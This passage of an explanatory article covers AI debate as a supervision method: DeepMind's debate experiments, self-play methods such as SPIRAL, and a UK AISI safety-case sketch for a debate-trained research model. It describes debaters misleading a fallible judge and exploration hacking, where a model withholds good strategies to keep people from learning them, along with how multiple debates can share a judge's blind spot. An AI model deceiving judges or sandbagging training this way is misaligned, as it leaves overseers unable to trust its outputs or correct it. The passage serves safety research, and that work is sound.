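The answer key never determined the rewards in the debate runs, but the researchers could still use it to check whether their methods were working. If they chose a word limit or a prompt partly because it gave better results, the key influenced training indirectly. A team working on open-ended research would have to make the same choices without an answer key.

In maths, the judge can also check an argument independently by redoing the calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive but unsound arguments could be much harder to detect when the answer depends on values or interpretation.

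The maths task made the judge's job harder in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even if Bob found a real gap in her proof, her answer might still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself to find out. This removes some of the advantage debate is supposed to gain from focusing on a single step. A task that rewarded sound reasoning might therefore suit debate better, provided someone could measure the results.

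### Self-play with a reward that nobody has to judge

Other researchers use self-play to make models better at reasoning, with rewards from known answers or the rules of a game.

| Training method | Opposed payoffs? | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's debate training | Yes | A weaker model's verdict |
| SPIRAL | Yes | The rules of a game |
| Self-debate reinforcement learning | No | An answer key |

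Kenton and colleagues describe SPIRAL as a way for language models to learn to reason by playing multi-turn zero-sum games against each other. Like the 2018 proposal, it trains models with opposed payoffs, but the rules of the game determine the winner, so the players don't have to persuade a judge. Its success would therefore show that competition can improve reasoning, but not that competition makes models truthful.

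*Learning from Self-Debate* trains a single model to solve problems alone and to make the private critiques it will need in a panel. A correct final answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. The model answers each problem several times, and the method discards problems on which every answer earns the same reward, since these don't show which answers to favour. Each remaining problem has both right and wrong answers, which the model can use to practise assessing disagreements.

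Two copies of this model could both earn +1 on the same question, so neither gains from the other's mistake. The model also can't raise its reward by flattering or confusing a judge. The method is therefore a sensible way to improve a panel, but it doesn't solve the supervision problem because it requires someone to already have the answers.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for a model trained by debate. The model would do AI research for the company that built it, inside an offline data centre. It might work for 12 hours and send back a report, after which the company would reset the data centre. The argument rests on four claims:

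1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where no change of strategy, however large, would gain either of them much.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays that low while the company uses the model.
4. Errors at that rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The DeepMind experiment provides a little evidence for the first claim. The team matched each version of one player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. They showed no clear sign of the cycles Irving and colleagues had feared, but these tests can't rule out a better strategy that neither player tried.

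Buhl and colleagues are particularly concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies. They don't yet know how to robustly guarantee that a model isn't exploration hacking.

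The second claim requires rules that make honesty the best strategy for both debaters, within realistic limits on computing power. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments, so it applies only when arguments are stable. It also needs human judgments that reward correct answers reliably enough. The DeepMind game wouldn't meet this standard because Bob can gain by misleading a fallible judge whenever Alice is right. The untrained debates by Elasky and colleagues addressed only a narrower requirement, that debate should give a weak judge more accurate labels to use as rewards.

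The error rate would also have to be much lower. At debate's peak, about 25% of Alice's answers were wrong. Most of these errors probably reflect the difficulty of the problems, since training on the answer key still left about 23% wrong. But the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so innocent mistakes count as dishonesty too.

The third claim depends on using debates about the model's answers and actions to keep training it while it works. None of the experiments above tested this. The DeepMind team evaluated its model on the same kind of problems it was trained on, whereas a research assistant would keep encountering new kinds.

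The fourth claim is about both the model and the setting. If 1% of the model's 10,000 actions are bad, the company has to show that 100 bad actions wouldn't be enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. The company checks the final report more strictly, using it only if it passes several debates. If a flawed report has a 10% chance of passing each debate and the debates fail independently, one flawed report in 1,000 passes three debates. The extra debates add little if the judge has a blind spot that affects all of them.

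Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. They make the task easier by assuming that the system isn't extremely superhuman and by leaving out questions that involve value judgments, where they expect people to be more biased. But Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate.
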